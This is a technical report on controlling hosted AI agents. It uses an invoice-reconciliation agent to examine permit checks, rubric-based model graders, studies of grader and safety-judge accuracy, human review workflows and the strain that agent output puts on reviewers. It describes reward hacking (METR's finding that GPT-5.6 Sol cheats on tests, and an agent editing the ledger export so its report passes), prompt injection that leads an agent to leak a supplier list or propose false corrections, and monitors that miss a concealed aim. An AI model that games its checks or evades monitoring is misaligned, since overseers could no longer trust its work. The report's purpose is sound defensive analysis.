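The company can build a basic version for the invoice agent because its own application makes the ledger corrections. When the accountant approves a correction, the application stores the invoice number, the amount and the version of the ledger entry. It later confirms, in the same database transaction that changes the ledger, that these details still match and that nobody has withdrawn or already used the approval. The session's log can't replace this check, because the accounting system doesn't read the log before making a change. *Guarded Commits* (2026) makes the same distinction between a log and a check for code changes. There, the agent may hold the credential for merging code that a person is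 reviewing elsewhere, so without a check at the merge, it can merge the code before the reviewer has answered.

Shell commands are harder to protect this way. In Anthropic's cloud sandbox, the company doesn't control the step that starts the script. If the company runs the sandbox itself, its worker could compare the script with the version the accountant approved and run it only if the two match.

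When approvals and ledger entries are in separate systems, the accounting system can't check both in a single transaction. In this case, Santos-Grueiro's design has the approval system issue a permit that the accounting system can use once, for one exact change, before it expires. If the accountant withdraws the approval after the permit is issued, the change can still go through until the permit expires. A shorter expiry time reduces this risk, but more permits expire before they can be used.

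## Graders that check the finished work

An accountant who has approved every action the invoice agent took still doesn't know whether its report is correct. In Claude Managed Agents, a grader can check the report through a feature called outcomes, which Anthropic released as a public beta on 19 May 2026.

### From the task to the verdict

Anthropic's *Define outcomes* describes how the feature works, and Nowicki and Bhat (2026), in *Outcomes*, add details from an example that Anthropic published:

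1. The customer's application sends the session a task description, a rubric and, optionally, a limit on the number of rounds. The limit is 3 by default and 20 at most.
2. The agent starts immediately and saves its work in the sandbox's output folder.
3. When the agent finishes a draft, the harness starts a grader with its own context. The grader has the same model and tools as the agent and receives the rubric, but not the agent's reasoning.
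4. The grader judges each criterion separately and explains which ones the work meets.
5. If the work falls short, the agent receives the explanation and revises. A new grader then checks the whole work again.

Each check ends with one of five results.

| Result | Meaning | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| satisfied | The work meets the rubric | The session goes idle |
| needs_revision | The work falls short, and rounds remain | The agent revises it |
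| max_iterations_reached | The work still falls short at the limit | The agent writes a closing message, and the session goes idle |
| failed | The rubric doesn't fit the work, for example because it contradicts the task description | The session goes idle |
| interrupted | Someone interrupted the session | Work on the outcome pauses, and the customer can start a new one |

The name "failed" is misleading, because a report with wrong totals gets needs_revision or, at the limit, max_iterations_reached.

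Only "satisfied" is an approval, but the agent's files remain after any other result. Suppose the invoice report still has a wrong total after the third round. The session goes idle, just as it would after a success, and the report stays in the output folder. Anthropic makes files available for download shortly after the agent finishes writing them, without waiting for a verdict. If the company's application downloads the report whenever a session goes idle, the accountant gets a rejected version that looks like an approved one. The application has to check the result before downloading the report. Anthropic says that Spiral, a writing service that uses outcomes, returns only drafts that have passed.

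A higher limit helps only if the agent can fix the fault. Nowicki and Bhat warn that when the grader finds the same kind of problem in every round, the customer pays for rounds that don't fix it.

### A research brief that passed in the third round

In their example, Nowicki and Bhat had an agent write a one-page brief on the economics of US public fast-charging stations for electric cars. The task description listed seven topics in a few words each, such as "named-operator economics". The rubric was much more specific. For that topic, it required the net profit or loss of a particular charging company from its most recent annual or quarterly report. The citation had to lead to the filing itself on the website of the SEC, the US securities regulator, not to a press release or news article.

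The grader also had to check every citation by opening the address, finding the quoted words on the page and confirming that they supported the claim in the brief.

| Round | Topics that passed | Source for the loss of EVgo, a charging company | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of 7 | A news article | needs_revision |
| 2 | 6 of 7 | EVgo's press release, as filed with the SEC | needs_revision |
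| 3 | 7 of 7 | EVgo's annual report for 2024 | satisfied |

The other fault in the first round was a missing figure for demand charges, the fees that utilities charge for peak power use. The draft described them as important, but the rubric required a figure. The whole run took about 13 minutes.

The press release was on the SEC's website, so it would have passed a rubric that only required a link to that site. The grader rejected it because the rubric explicitly excluded press releases. All the rejected versions would have met the task description alone, since each included information about demand charges and a named company.

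Nowicki and Bhat write, "The default failure mode is a grader that approves everything." If the rubric only requires the brief to cover demand charges, the grader can pass it after finding a paragraph on the subject, without opening a source. If the rubric requires a dollar figure per kilowatt or a share of operating costs, the grader has to find that figure before it can pass the brief. Nowicki and Bhat recommend erring on the strict side, because an overly strict grader adds an extra round, while an overly lenient one accepts a bad version and ends the loop.

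An engineer at Anthropic had the same problem in March 2026 with a similar loop for building web applications. Agents that graded their own work praised it even when it was plainly mediocre. A separate grader was easier to make critical, but it was lenient too. It found real faults, then decided they were unimportant and approved the work. It also tested superficially. The engineer repeatedly read the grader's logs, looked for verdicts he disagreed with and changed its instructions. After several rounds, he found the grading reasonable, though it still missed bugs in less obvious features.

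Even the strict rubric for the research brief didn't produce a fully correct verdict. The approved version fell short in two ways that Nowicki and Bhat don't mention:

- The annual report wasn't EVgo's most recent filing. The run took place on 6 May 2026. The company had announced its 2025 results on 3 March, as EVgo's *Form 8-K* (2026) records, and EVgo's *Form 10-Q* (2026), which covers the first quarter of 2026, dates from 5 May.
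- The quotation that was meant to support the loss is only the heading of a table, with the currency and the dates. It contains no loss, yet the grader reported that all six quotations supported their claims.

The grader's explanations contained no objection to the age of the figures in any round, although the first draft used a loss from early 2024. The grader would have had to search for newer filings to apply the words "most recent", and the rubric didn't include that instruction. A rubric that named the financial year would have been easier to apply. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) excluded criteria like "most recent" from their test of model graders in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, because nobody can verify that information is the "most up-to-date" unless the rubric fixes a date or a source.

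### A rubric for the invoice report

Suppose the company attaches the month's exchange rates as a file, rates.csv. A rubric for the invoice report could then read:

1. Count the files in the invoice folder and the invoices in the report. State both numbers. They must be equal.
2. For every mismatch, the report gives the invoice number, the amount on the invoice, the amount in the ledger export and the difference. Open each of these invoices and the export, and confirm the amounts.
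3. Every conversion uses the rate in rates.csv for the date of the invoice. Recalculate each converted amount.
4. The total at the end equals the sum of the differences. State both figures.
5. For each fault, name the invoice and give the correct value. Ignore layout and wording.

The instructions to open, count and recalculate follow Nowicki and Bhat's advice to make the grader produce evidence. They don't prescribe particular commands, because a check that depends on one may be silently skipped if it is unavailable. The last point gives the agent something to act on and keeps the grader from spending rounds on style.

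This rubric should catch a missing invoice, a wrong exchange rate or an addition error. It won't catch the following:

| What happened | Why the report can still pass |
|---|---|
| The agent sent the supplier list to an attacker | The upload leaves no trace in the report |
| The agent proposed a false ledger correction | The proposal went to the company's application and isn't part of the report |
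| The agent deleted an invoice before it wrote the report | Both counts are one lower and still equal |
| The agent changed the ledger export | The report agrees with the changed export |
| A supplier billed for goods it never delivered | The report gives the amount on the invoice correctly |

To detect the deletion and the changed export, the company's application could count the invoices and calculate a checksum of the export (a short code that changes when the file does) before the session starts. If the rubric includes both values, the grader can compare the files with them and report the deletion, but it can't restore what was deleted.

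No wording would help with the supplier list, which is gone by the time the grader checks the work, or with the false correction, which only the company's application can reject. Detecting the undelivered goods requires checking delivery records, which neither the agent nor the grader has.

### How well model graders apply a rubric

Anthropic reports that outcomes raised task success by up to 10 points over an ordinary prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest tasks. Success in creating Word documents rose by 8.4% and in creating presentations by 10.1%. These are internal results, and the announcement doesn't describe the tasks or give their number. The results indicate that grading and revision improve the work, but they don't measure how often the grader passes work it should reject.

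Other studies have compared model graders with people, though none of them tested the outcomes grader itself. Peng and colleagues collected 2,458 cases, each with one criterion and a piece of agent work. Annotators had established whether the work met the criterion, and 18 models then had to decide the same question. The score, balanced accuracy, gives equal importance to both kinds of error:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of met criteria judged as met + share of unmet criteria judged as unmet)

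Peng and colleagues calculated it for each category of criterion and averaged the results. Random answers score 50.

| Grader | Research reports | Coding runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.4 | 83.0 |
| Human annotators | 94.5 | 90.5 |

The best models did about as well as individual annotators, whose answers also fed into the reference labels. The coding runs were harder, probably because the grader had to read a record of everything the agent did, which was on average about seven times as long as a research report. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the default model in Anthropic's research-brief example, scored only 72.1 on criteria about the agent's use of tools. Peng and colleagues had removed ambiguous criteria beforehand, so a company's hastily written rubric may give worse results.

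Graders often accepted partial evidence for a whole criterion. In one case, an agent refused to show a password but revealed the confidential instruction not to share it. The criterion was about revealing instructions, yet the grader passed the agent because it had protected the password. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) found the same tendency. Its model grader agreed with people on 91.8% of 1,080 rubric items, and in the most common disagreement, it gave full credit where people gave half. Other graders are too strict. For example, GPT-5.4 often invented extra requirements when it judged coding runs.

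The number of criteria per request can also affect accuracy. When Peng and colleagues gave the graders four or five criteria at once about a coding run, every model they tested became less accurate, often by more than ten points. For research reports, the effect was small and mixed. Anthropic says the outcomes grader scores each criterion independently, but doesn't say whether it does so in separate requests.

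A loop that stops at the first approval makes occasional leniency more serious. Suppose the report contains one fault that the agent can't fix, and the grader overlooks it with probability q in each round. If the rounds are independent, the probability that the fault gets through within n rounds is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 0.1, this probability is 27% for 3 rounds and 88% for 20. Assuming independence between rounds can make these figures too low or too high. A grader that misreads the same passage every time will pass the fault in the first round, and one that reliably recognizes it will never pass it. Real graders fall between these extremes, so a higher limit on rounds gives the agent more chances to improve the report but also the grader more chances to make a mistake.

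Asking the same grader several times and taking the majority verdict reduces random errors. Peng and colleagues found that three to five votes give most of the benefit. More votes can't correct an error the grader makes consistently.

*ClawTrack* (2026) reports the most favourable result. Claude Opus 4.8 scored individual steps of agents' work on four scales, and its scores agreed closely with the experts' average, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.851 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). Most disagreements were small. The comparison covers only 50 steps, and the grader had a rubric written for each task. The result suggests that a strong model can grade well if people have prepared the criteria carefully.

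### Grading safety from the record or from the files

Graders do less well at detecting harm. A model judge from *OS-Harm*, a 2025 benchmark of agents that operate a computer, detected 39 of 61 unsafe runs and wrongly flagged 2 of 89 safe ones. Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) reproduced these figures in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* before testing their own judges.

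*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu et al., 2026) compared a model judge with a combination of fixed rules and model grading. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, received the complete transcript, including every tool call, and the rules' code. It still missed 12 of the 27 safety violations (44%) that the combined method found, though with so few cases the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 28% to 63%. It missed 15 of 118 (13%) failures to recover from technical errors, which often appear in the transcript as error codes.

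When Ye and colleagues added the full logs of the services the agent had used, the judge missed the same 12 violations and raised two false alarms, so missing information doesn't explain the safety result. Code that compares a tool call with a list of forbidden actions applies the rule every time, whereas the judge sometimes produced justifications for the agent's violations. But the code only catches actions on the list.

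In the scoring formula of Ye and colleagues, safety multiplies everything else:

score = safety × (α × completion + β × robustness), where α + β = 1

Robustness is the share of failing tools that the agent later used successfully. A forbidden action sets safety to 0, which makes the whole score 0 no matter how good the finished work is. The company could apply the same rule to its invoice report. Its application would use ordinary code to search the session's record for forbidden tool calls and check the totals, and it would discard any report that failed either check, even if the grader had passed it. The grader would then judge only what code can't, such as whether the explanation of a mismatch makes sense.

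Setia and colleagues examined whether a judge should read the record of a run or inspect the files and systems the agent left behind. One judge received only the record. Another had tools for inspecting the result but no record. Across three test environments, they judged 127 runs that had caused harm:

| | Recognized from the record | Not recognized from the record |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized from the result | 66 | 33 |
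| Not recognized from the result | 10 | 18 |

The judge that inspected the result found more harm overall than the judge that read the record, but it also flagged more of the 86 harmless runs (14, compared with 6). In one case, it missed a deletion because it couldn't distinguish a deleted file from one that had never existed. It also missed cases in which the agent obeyed a harmful instruction without changing anything lasting.

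The outcomes grader is closer to the study's judge that was not given the record, because it starts with only the rubric and the finished work, though it can open files in the sandbox. Unlike the study's judges, it isn't told to search for harm unless the customer writes that instruction into the rubric.

Giving one judge both kinds of evidence didn't solve the problem. On 150 runs, the judge without the record averaged 18.5 tool calls to gather evidence, while the judge that also had the record averaged 7.4, apparently because it relied on the account it was given. This supports Anthropic's decision to keep the agent's reasoning away from the grader. Setia and colleagues instead recommend using two separate judges and having someone look into the cases where they disagree. Their samples are small, they didn't repeat the judgements to check whether they were stable, and which judge did better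 varied by environment.

### A grader with the agent's own model

The outcomes grader runs on the same model as the agent, so it may show self-preference, which *Beyond the Surface* (2025) defines as a model's tendency to favour its own responses when it acts as a judge. The evidence for this bias is not clear-cut. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that early studies didn't separate it from real differences in quality. A strong model that prefers its own answers to those of a much weaker one may be judging correctly.

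Ye and colleagues tested for self-preference by changing both the judge and the model that played the user in their conversation tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first among three agents with every judge, leading by 2.6 points with a Claude judge, 2.6 with GPT-5.4 and 5.3 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the Claude judge didn't favour it.

A grader that runs on the same model as the agent may make the same errors, even if it doesn't favour the agent. If the agent confuses two date formats and picks the wrong exchange rate, the grader may confuse them too and confirm the result. The studies above don't measure how often this happens, but the figures for different models suggest that changing the grader's model would help. Peng and colleagues found that the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding runs. A grader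 from another company would therefore often notice what the first one missed. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) develops this idea by having one model check another judge's reasoning.

The request that starts an outcome has no field for choosing the grader's model. The company could still download the report and have a different model check it against the same rubric, at extra cost.

A separate context also doesn't fully protect the grader from the agent's influence. The agent wrote the finished work that the grader reads, so it can still influence the grader that way, although Nowicki and Bhat write that it can't talk the grader into anything. For example, the report might confidently state that someone has verified all totals. *Chain-of-Models* lists appeals to authority and to majority opinion among the things that can bias a model judge. The rubric for the invoice report also requires the grader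 to open invoices, so it may read the attacker's planted text just as the agent did. Recalculating the totals in code avoids this, because the wording of an invoice doesn't affect how code adds the amounts.

### Agents that exploit the check

Graders also have to deal with agents that try to pass a check without doing the work. The evaluator METR (2026) encountered this in June when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test included more than 100 tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

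METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored those runs:

| Scoring of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
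|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement, but accepting every run that passed would have given the model a time horizon more than twenty times as long as METR's usual method does.

The test shows that a current model can try to pass a task in ways its setters had ruled out. It doesn't show how often a hosted agent would exploit a rubric, because the tasks were software tests, the model was OpenAI's, and METR believes that prompts and task wording affect how often models cheat. OpenAI also had to approve the publication because METR had received confidential information, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

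The invoice agent could do something similar without any attacker. If the grader keeps rejecting the report because a total doesn't match the ledger export, the agent could change the export to match the report. The checksum in the rubric would expose it, but the checksum is there only because the company anticipated such a change.

METR could count such runs as failures because it looked at how the model reached its results. The outcomes grader can't do that, since it doesn't receive the record of the agent's actions. The company has that record in the session's event log, and a person or program has to read it to find out whether an approved report was honestly produced.

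## Review tasks: a person judges a plan or a result

A company can add a review task to the process so that a person judges the agent's plan or result. The reviewer may know relevant facts that aren't covered by the rubric a grader applies. For example, an accountant reading an invoice report may remember that one supplier's goods never arrived.

| | Approval request | Review of a plan | Review of a result |
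|---|---|---|---|
| What the person judges | One tool call | The steps the agent intends to take | A report, a set of code changes or a list of corrections |
| When | Just before the call runs | Before the agent starts the work | After the work, before anyone uses it |
| What the person can compare it with | Often only the text of a command | The original request | The request, the source documents and the rest of the result |
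| What a refusal prevents | That call | The whole approach | Use of the result, but not the actions that produced it |

Approving a plan doesn't limit the agent to that plan. If the accountant approves a plan to read the invoices and write a report, the agent can still try a command that isn't in the plan, and only the controls on individual actions can stop it.

Some companies rely mainly on reviewing results. Anthropic reports that Nuro runs research agents overnight in Claude Code's auto mode, and that the agents return finished pull requests for review by morning. A classifier checks their actions as they work, so the morning review may be the first time a person looks at the work.

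### From the new task to the recorded decision

The agent review loop in Apache Airflow, an open-source program that runs scheduled data jobs, shows most stages of a review task. Airflow's *Human-in-the-loop (HITL) review for agents* explains that the job pauses after the agent's first output and a reviewer opens it on a chat page. If the reviewer approves the output, it passes to the rest of the job. If the reviewer rejects it, the task fails. The reviewer can also request changes in writing, and the agent then revises the output and returns it for review. The page accepts no decisions during the revision, so nobody can approve a version that is about to be replaced.

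By default, a reviewer sees at most five versions and has to approve or reject the fifth. If the reviewer requests changes to the fifth version, the task fails without running the model again. This is stricter than the outcomes feature in Claude Managed Agents, where a session that reaches its limit goes idle, as it would after a success.

Airflow's review loop has no documented setting for assigning a reviewer. Orkes, which sells a commercial version of the open-source workflow program Conductor, has one in its *Human* task. A company assigns the task to a person or group, and someone claims it and fills in a form. If nobody claims it within a set number of minutes, it goes to the next group on the list.

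The last step is to record the decision. Airflow keeps every version and the feedback from each round, but its documented fields for a decision are only the action, the feedback and the round, so they leave out the reviewer's name. Conductor's *Agent approval* advises developers to record who approved, which version of the policy applied and what the person saw. Without a record of what the person saw, an auditor who finds a wrong correction can't tell whether the accountant overlooked the invoice or was never shown it.

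*Human-in-the-loop patterns*, from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, includes sample code that saves the reviewer's name, the decision, the time and the reason. Cloudflare calls this record immutable, but the code creates an ordinary database table that other code in the application could change. The sample also accepts any name the calling program supplies, and its approval page supplies "admin" for everyone. A company that needs reliable records has to add a login check and protect the table.

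### Waiting, timeouts and who may decide

Reviewers may take days to answer, so the system has to keep the work intact and decide what silence means.

| System | Who may decide | What happens if nobody answers | Is the reviewed content fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare's workflow approval | Whoever the developer's application allows | The developer's code decides | Yes in the sample, which processes the record it saved before the wait |
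| Airflow's review loop | No documented way to assign a reviewer | The task fails if it has a time limit, which is off by default | Yes, Airflow stores each version |
| Conductor's human task | Any person or program that can update the task | The task stays open | Yes in the sample, which runs the stored plan |
| Orkes' human task | The assigned people, or anyone if there is no assignment | The next group gets it, then by default anyone | The developer can make fields read-only |
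| Strands' approval handler | Whoever the developer's application asks | No documented time limit | The request covers one pending tool call |
| Custom tool in Claude Managed Agents | Whoever the customer's application allows | The session stays paused | Yes, if the application saves and applies the original request |

Cloudflare's approvals can wait for months without keeping the agent running. The sample code sends a reminder after four hours and alerts a manager after 24. According to its section on timeouts, an expired wait returns no approval, and the developer's code must check for this. However, the basic sample waits up to seven days and then processes an expense without that check, so a developer who copied it unchanged would apparently have expenses processed even if nobody responded.

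Airflow's general tools for human input have a similar risk. Astronomer, which sells a hosted version of Airflow, explains that if the time limit expires, these tools use a preset default answer and the task succeeds. If the default is "approve", any request that nobody answers in time is approved. Without a default, the task fails.

The Airflow loop built for agents always fails on a timeout, which is safer, but it isn't suited to long waits. It keeps the agent's message history in the worker process's memory, so until the review ends it occupies a worker slot, one of a limited number of places for running tasks.

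In Orkes, a timeout can remove a restriction on who may decide. Suppose the company assigns corrections to its two senior accountants for an hour and names no other group. If neither claims the task within the hour, anyone can then claim it by default. To keep the restriction, the company can leave out the time limit or set the workflow to fail when time runs out.

Open-source Conductor preserves a paused workflow through restarts and software updates. However, Conductor's *Human Task* explains that an outside program can also complete the task, for example with a message from a queue, so a completed task doesn't guarantee that a person made the decision.

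Conductor's *Human-in-the-loop* gives an example in which a model plans a tool call, a person reviews it, and the next step runs the call exactly as planned. The agent can't substitute a different call during the wait. But the sample doesn't check the reviewer's answer, so the call runs once the review task is complete, even if the company's application recorded a refusal by completing the task with the answer "no". To stop a refused call, the application has to mark the task as failed, or the developer has to add a branch for refusals.

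Another Conductor example requires a review only if a result's confidence is below 0.8 or its amount is above 1,000. The review happens after the tool call has run, so the reviewer can stop later steps but not the call itself.

Fixed content can also become outdated. Cloudflare has a separate feature for approving calls in model-written code. After approval, it runs the same code again and takes the results of earlier calls from a log. The approved call therefore has the arguments the person saw, but if the code read a ledger balance on Friday and the person approves on Monday, the code still uses Friday's balance.

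Strands Agents is a kit for building agents. Its *Human in the Loop* describes an approval handler that pauses before each tool call, except for tools the developer has exempted. The handler doesn't include a review of results, but a developer could approximate one by giving the agent a tool that submits the finished report and requiring approval for that tool. If the developer also turns on trust mode, a reviewer who answers "trust" approves all later calls to the same tool in that session, so later reports would be submitted without review. The developer can exclude individual tools from trust mode.

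### Ledger corrections that only the company can apply

The invoice task allows a stronger arrangement, in which the agent can propose ledger corrections but has no means of making them. Claude Managed Agents has no ready-made review task, so the company builds one around its custom tool:

1. The agent calls propose_correction with an invoice number and a new amount, and the session pauses.
2. The company's application checks that the invoice exists and the amount is within its limits. It saves the proposal with the current version of the ledger entry.
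3. The application shows the accountant the proposal beside the ledger entry, the original invoice and the purchase order.
4. The accountant approves, rejects or requests a change.
5. After an approval, the application confirms that the ledger entry is unchanged and writes the saved amount to the ledger.
6. The application returns the outcome to the agent as the tool's result, and the session resumes.

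The documents in the third step should come from the company's own systems, because the agent could have altered the copies in its sandbox. The purchase order matters because the attacker may have written the invoice. If the invoice states an inflated amount, a fraudulent correction would match it.

The arrangement also works only if the agent has no other way to change the ledger. If the company connects an accounting service through an MCP server, or stores a key with write access in the vault, the agent could change an entry without creating a proposal.

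A long wait doesn't lose the agent's work. Anthropic keeps a session's history until the customer deletes it. It also saves the sandbox's state, including every file, when the session goes idle. A ledger export that the agent damaged before the pause is therefore still damaged afterwards, and it lacks any entries that colleagues added to the real ledger during the pause.

The application could instead answer "received" immediately so that the agent can continue with other invoices. The service accepts a second result for the same call, but it has no effect, so the application must report the accountant's decision in a new user message. Under auto, that message counts as authorization, so it shouldn't contain text from a supplier.

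Keeping the call open prevents an agent in an ordinary session from submitting more proposals while the accountant is busy. If the call returned immediately, the agent could submit hundreds before anyone read the first.

Either way, the accountant reviews only the correction. By default, the built-in tools run without approval, so the agent may already have deleted an invoice, sent the supplier list over an open network or put confidential details in a web search. Rejecting the correction undoes none of this. The accountant may not suspect any of it, because a proposal contains only an invoice number and an amount. The application could retrieve the session's tool calls from the event history and list the commands and web requests beside the proposal. An accountant who noticed something odd could then report it, though the data might already have been deleted or leaked.

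### Do people read plans more closely?

In Anthropic's figures from August 2026, the main ones on this subject, Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that users scrutinize plans more.

That is plausible, since a plan describes the work in ordinary language and comes up less often than a command. But a plan also contains more that a user can object to. Suppose users objected to each step of a plan exactly as often as they reject a permission request, in 3% of cases. If the objections were independent, the share of 16-step plans with at least one objection would be

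1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 39%

So the two rates can differ this much even if users pay no more attention to each step in a plan than to a single command. Real plans vary in length and their steps aren't independent, so the calculation shows only that another explanation fits the numbers.

People also have different reasons for refusing. A user may reject a harmless plan because it uses the wrong software library or because the user has had a better idea. Rejecting a plan wastes little effort, since the agent hasn't done the work yet. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the rejected plans were faulty or how many faulty plans users accepted, so the 39% is not a detection rate. Measuring detection would require planting faults in plans, as Anthropic did with permission requests in its study of testers.

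### Twice as many pull requests per reviewer

Agents can produce work faster than people can review it. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its engineers' output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

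The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew only to 1.5 times. He and colleagues didn't measure how long reviewers spent reading, but the effect on time per review can be estimated:

time per review = (number of reviewers × hours each) / number of reviews

If each reviewer spends as many hours as before and the same share of pull requests gets reviewed, the time per review falls to 48% of what it was (1.5 / 3.1). A 15-minute review would shrink to about 7 minutes. To keep reviews at 15 minutes, a reviewer who used to spend 10 hours a month on them would need almost 21.

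The company avoided part of this squeeze on reviewers' time by leaving more pull requests without human review. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. With this included, the time per review falls to about 63% of what it was, or from 15 minutes to 9.5. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the reviewer of a typical one would have about 9 seconds per line instead of 26.

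The percentages can also be converted into numbers of pull requests. For every 100 that the company handled before the change, it later handled 310:

| Human review | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

The number of pull requests that people commented on grew only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. Most of the additional pull requests were approved without comment or received no human review. A reviewer may read carefully and still approve without comment, so these numbers can't show how many reviews were superficial.

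Automated review filled much of the gap, rising from about 19% to 84% of pull requests. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change didn't rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures don't capture defects that nobody has found yet or code that will be hard to maintain.

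The company was unusually favourable to AI and did not limit spending on AI tools, so its growth in output is better treated as an upper bound than as typical. Developers also chose when to start using AI, so the size of AI's effect on output is uncertain. The review figures come from one company and may not apply to accountants.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI-related code projects from 224 organizations on GitHub. About 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use had a formal review by someone other than the author, and this rate held steady. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically lower, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. This gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very active accounts caused it. Among accounts that the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate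 fell from about 50% in early 2024, before agentic coding tools were in use, to below 30%.

Replacing approval requests with a classifier can give reviewers more work. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests. If auto mode caused the entire increase and reviewers' hours stayed the same, each pull request would get 20% less review time. But users chose the mode themselves, so the more productive ones may have been more likely to turn it on.

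Reviewers can use AI too. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. But 89% checked whether AI comments on the pull requests they reviewed were valid, which also takes time. The results don't support the idea that AI review removes the difficulties caused by higher volume.

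Conductor suggests having a model judge every output and sending only the rejected ones to a person. This saves the most time, but the person never sees a faulty result that the model accepts, and model graders tend to be lenient.

He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review and setting targets for how many people review and how thoroughly. For the invoice agent, the company could have the accountant review every correction above 500 euros and a random quarter of the smaller ones. A single false correction of 400 euros would have a 75% chance of getting through unread. If an attacker tried five, the chance that the accountant would see none of them would fall to 0.75⁵, or about 24%. The application should choose the sample itself, because an agent that could predict which corrections the accountant will read could hide a false one among the rest.

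## What the combined controls catch and what passes through

A company can apply permission policies, network limits, a grader and an accountant's review to the same invoice run. How much they stop in combination depends on how the company configures them and whether they tend to miss the same problems.

### The invoice task with default and restrictive settings

Suppose the company runs its invoice task twice, once with the defaults of Claude Managed Agents and the simplest possible application, and once with settings chosen for the task.

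| | Default run | Restrictive run |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in tools | always_allow for all eight | auto for bash, web tools disabled, always_allow for the rest |
| Network | Unrestricted | Limited, with no hosts listed and the exchange rates in a file |
| Ledger corrections | The application applies each one | The accountant compares each one with the original invoice and the purchase order |
| Finished report | The application downloads it when the session goes idle | A grader checks it first, with a rubric that states the number of invoices |

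In both runs, the agent follows the planted text in the doctored invoice. This assumption is pessimistic, since current Claude models resisted nearly every attack in the Trajectory Labs test, but it separates the effect of the controls from the model's own resistance. The agent also deletes two invoices it takes for duplicates and uses one wrong exchange rate.

| What happens | Default run | Restrictive run |
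|---|---|---|
| The agent opens the doctored invoice | The call runs | The call runs |
| It tries to upload the supplier list | The list reaches the attacker | The server may refuse the command, and the network blocks the connection if it doesn't |
| It deletes two invoices | The report omits them | The server may refuse the command. If it doesn't, the grader should find two invoices too few |
| It uses a wrong exchange rate | The error stays in the report | The grader should find it and return the report |
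| It proposes the false correction | The ledger changes | The accountant can reject it |
| A supplier has billed for goods it never delivered | The report treats the invoice as correct | The report treats the invoice as correct |

The default run never pauses, and its session goes idle just as it would after faultless work. In the restrictive run, the network limit is the only protection that doesn't depend on the server, the grader or the accountant judging the agent's actions correctly.

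The run may still fail even if the judgement is correct. If the agent can't restore the deleted invoices, the report will fail in every round, and the company has to start again from its originals. Even when nothing goes wrong, the restrictive settings also require someone to attach the rates each month and read every correction.

### Four causes of harm against six controls

The next table sets the four causes of harmful actions against the controls. It combines the test results from earlier sections with what each control can check by design.

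| Control | Overeager action | Honest mistake | Prompt injection | Misaligned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled tool | Caught if the action needs that tool | Caught if the action needs that tool | Caught if the action needs that tool | Caught if the action needs that tool |
| Network limit | Catches contact with unlisted hosts, but not local damage | Catches contact with unlisted hosts, but not local damage | Catches uploads to unlisted hosts, but not false corrections | Catches contact with unlisted hosts, but not local damage |
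| Action classifier | Missed 17% in Anthropic's test and far more in an outside test of ambiguous requests | Often missed when the decisive fact is in a tool result | Catches most tested uploads, without reading the planted text | Can catch an action that looks harmful, but not a harmless-looking one |
| Approval request | Caught if the person reads the request and knows the limits | Caught if the request shows what the action will affect | Missed if the harmful part is inside a script | Missed if the action looks routine |
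| Grader | Checks only the traces left in the files | Catches errors that the rubric covers | Can catch false figures, but not an upload | May share the fault, since it runs on the same model |
| Review of the result | Comes after the action | Catches errors the reviewer can compare with other documents | Can catch a false correction, but not an upload | Catches only faults that show in the result |

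The first two rows are nearly the same in every column, because a disabled tool or a closed route stops an action whatever caused it. Anthropic tuned its classifier to catch overeager actions and honest mistakes, the two causes it had examples of from internal tests, but expects it to help with the other causes too.

The last column is based mainly on argument rather than measurement. Anthropic argues that a classifier that judges actions complements a monitor that reads the model's reasoning. The classifier may catch a rule-breaking action by a model that conceals a harmful aim, and the monitor may find a harmful aim in the reasoning of a model whose actions look harmless.

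A company using the hosted service can check what its agent did, but it can't search the agent's reasoning for a hidden aim. According to Anthropic's *Reference*, the thinking events in a session show that the model is making progress but don't include what it thought.

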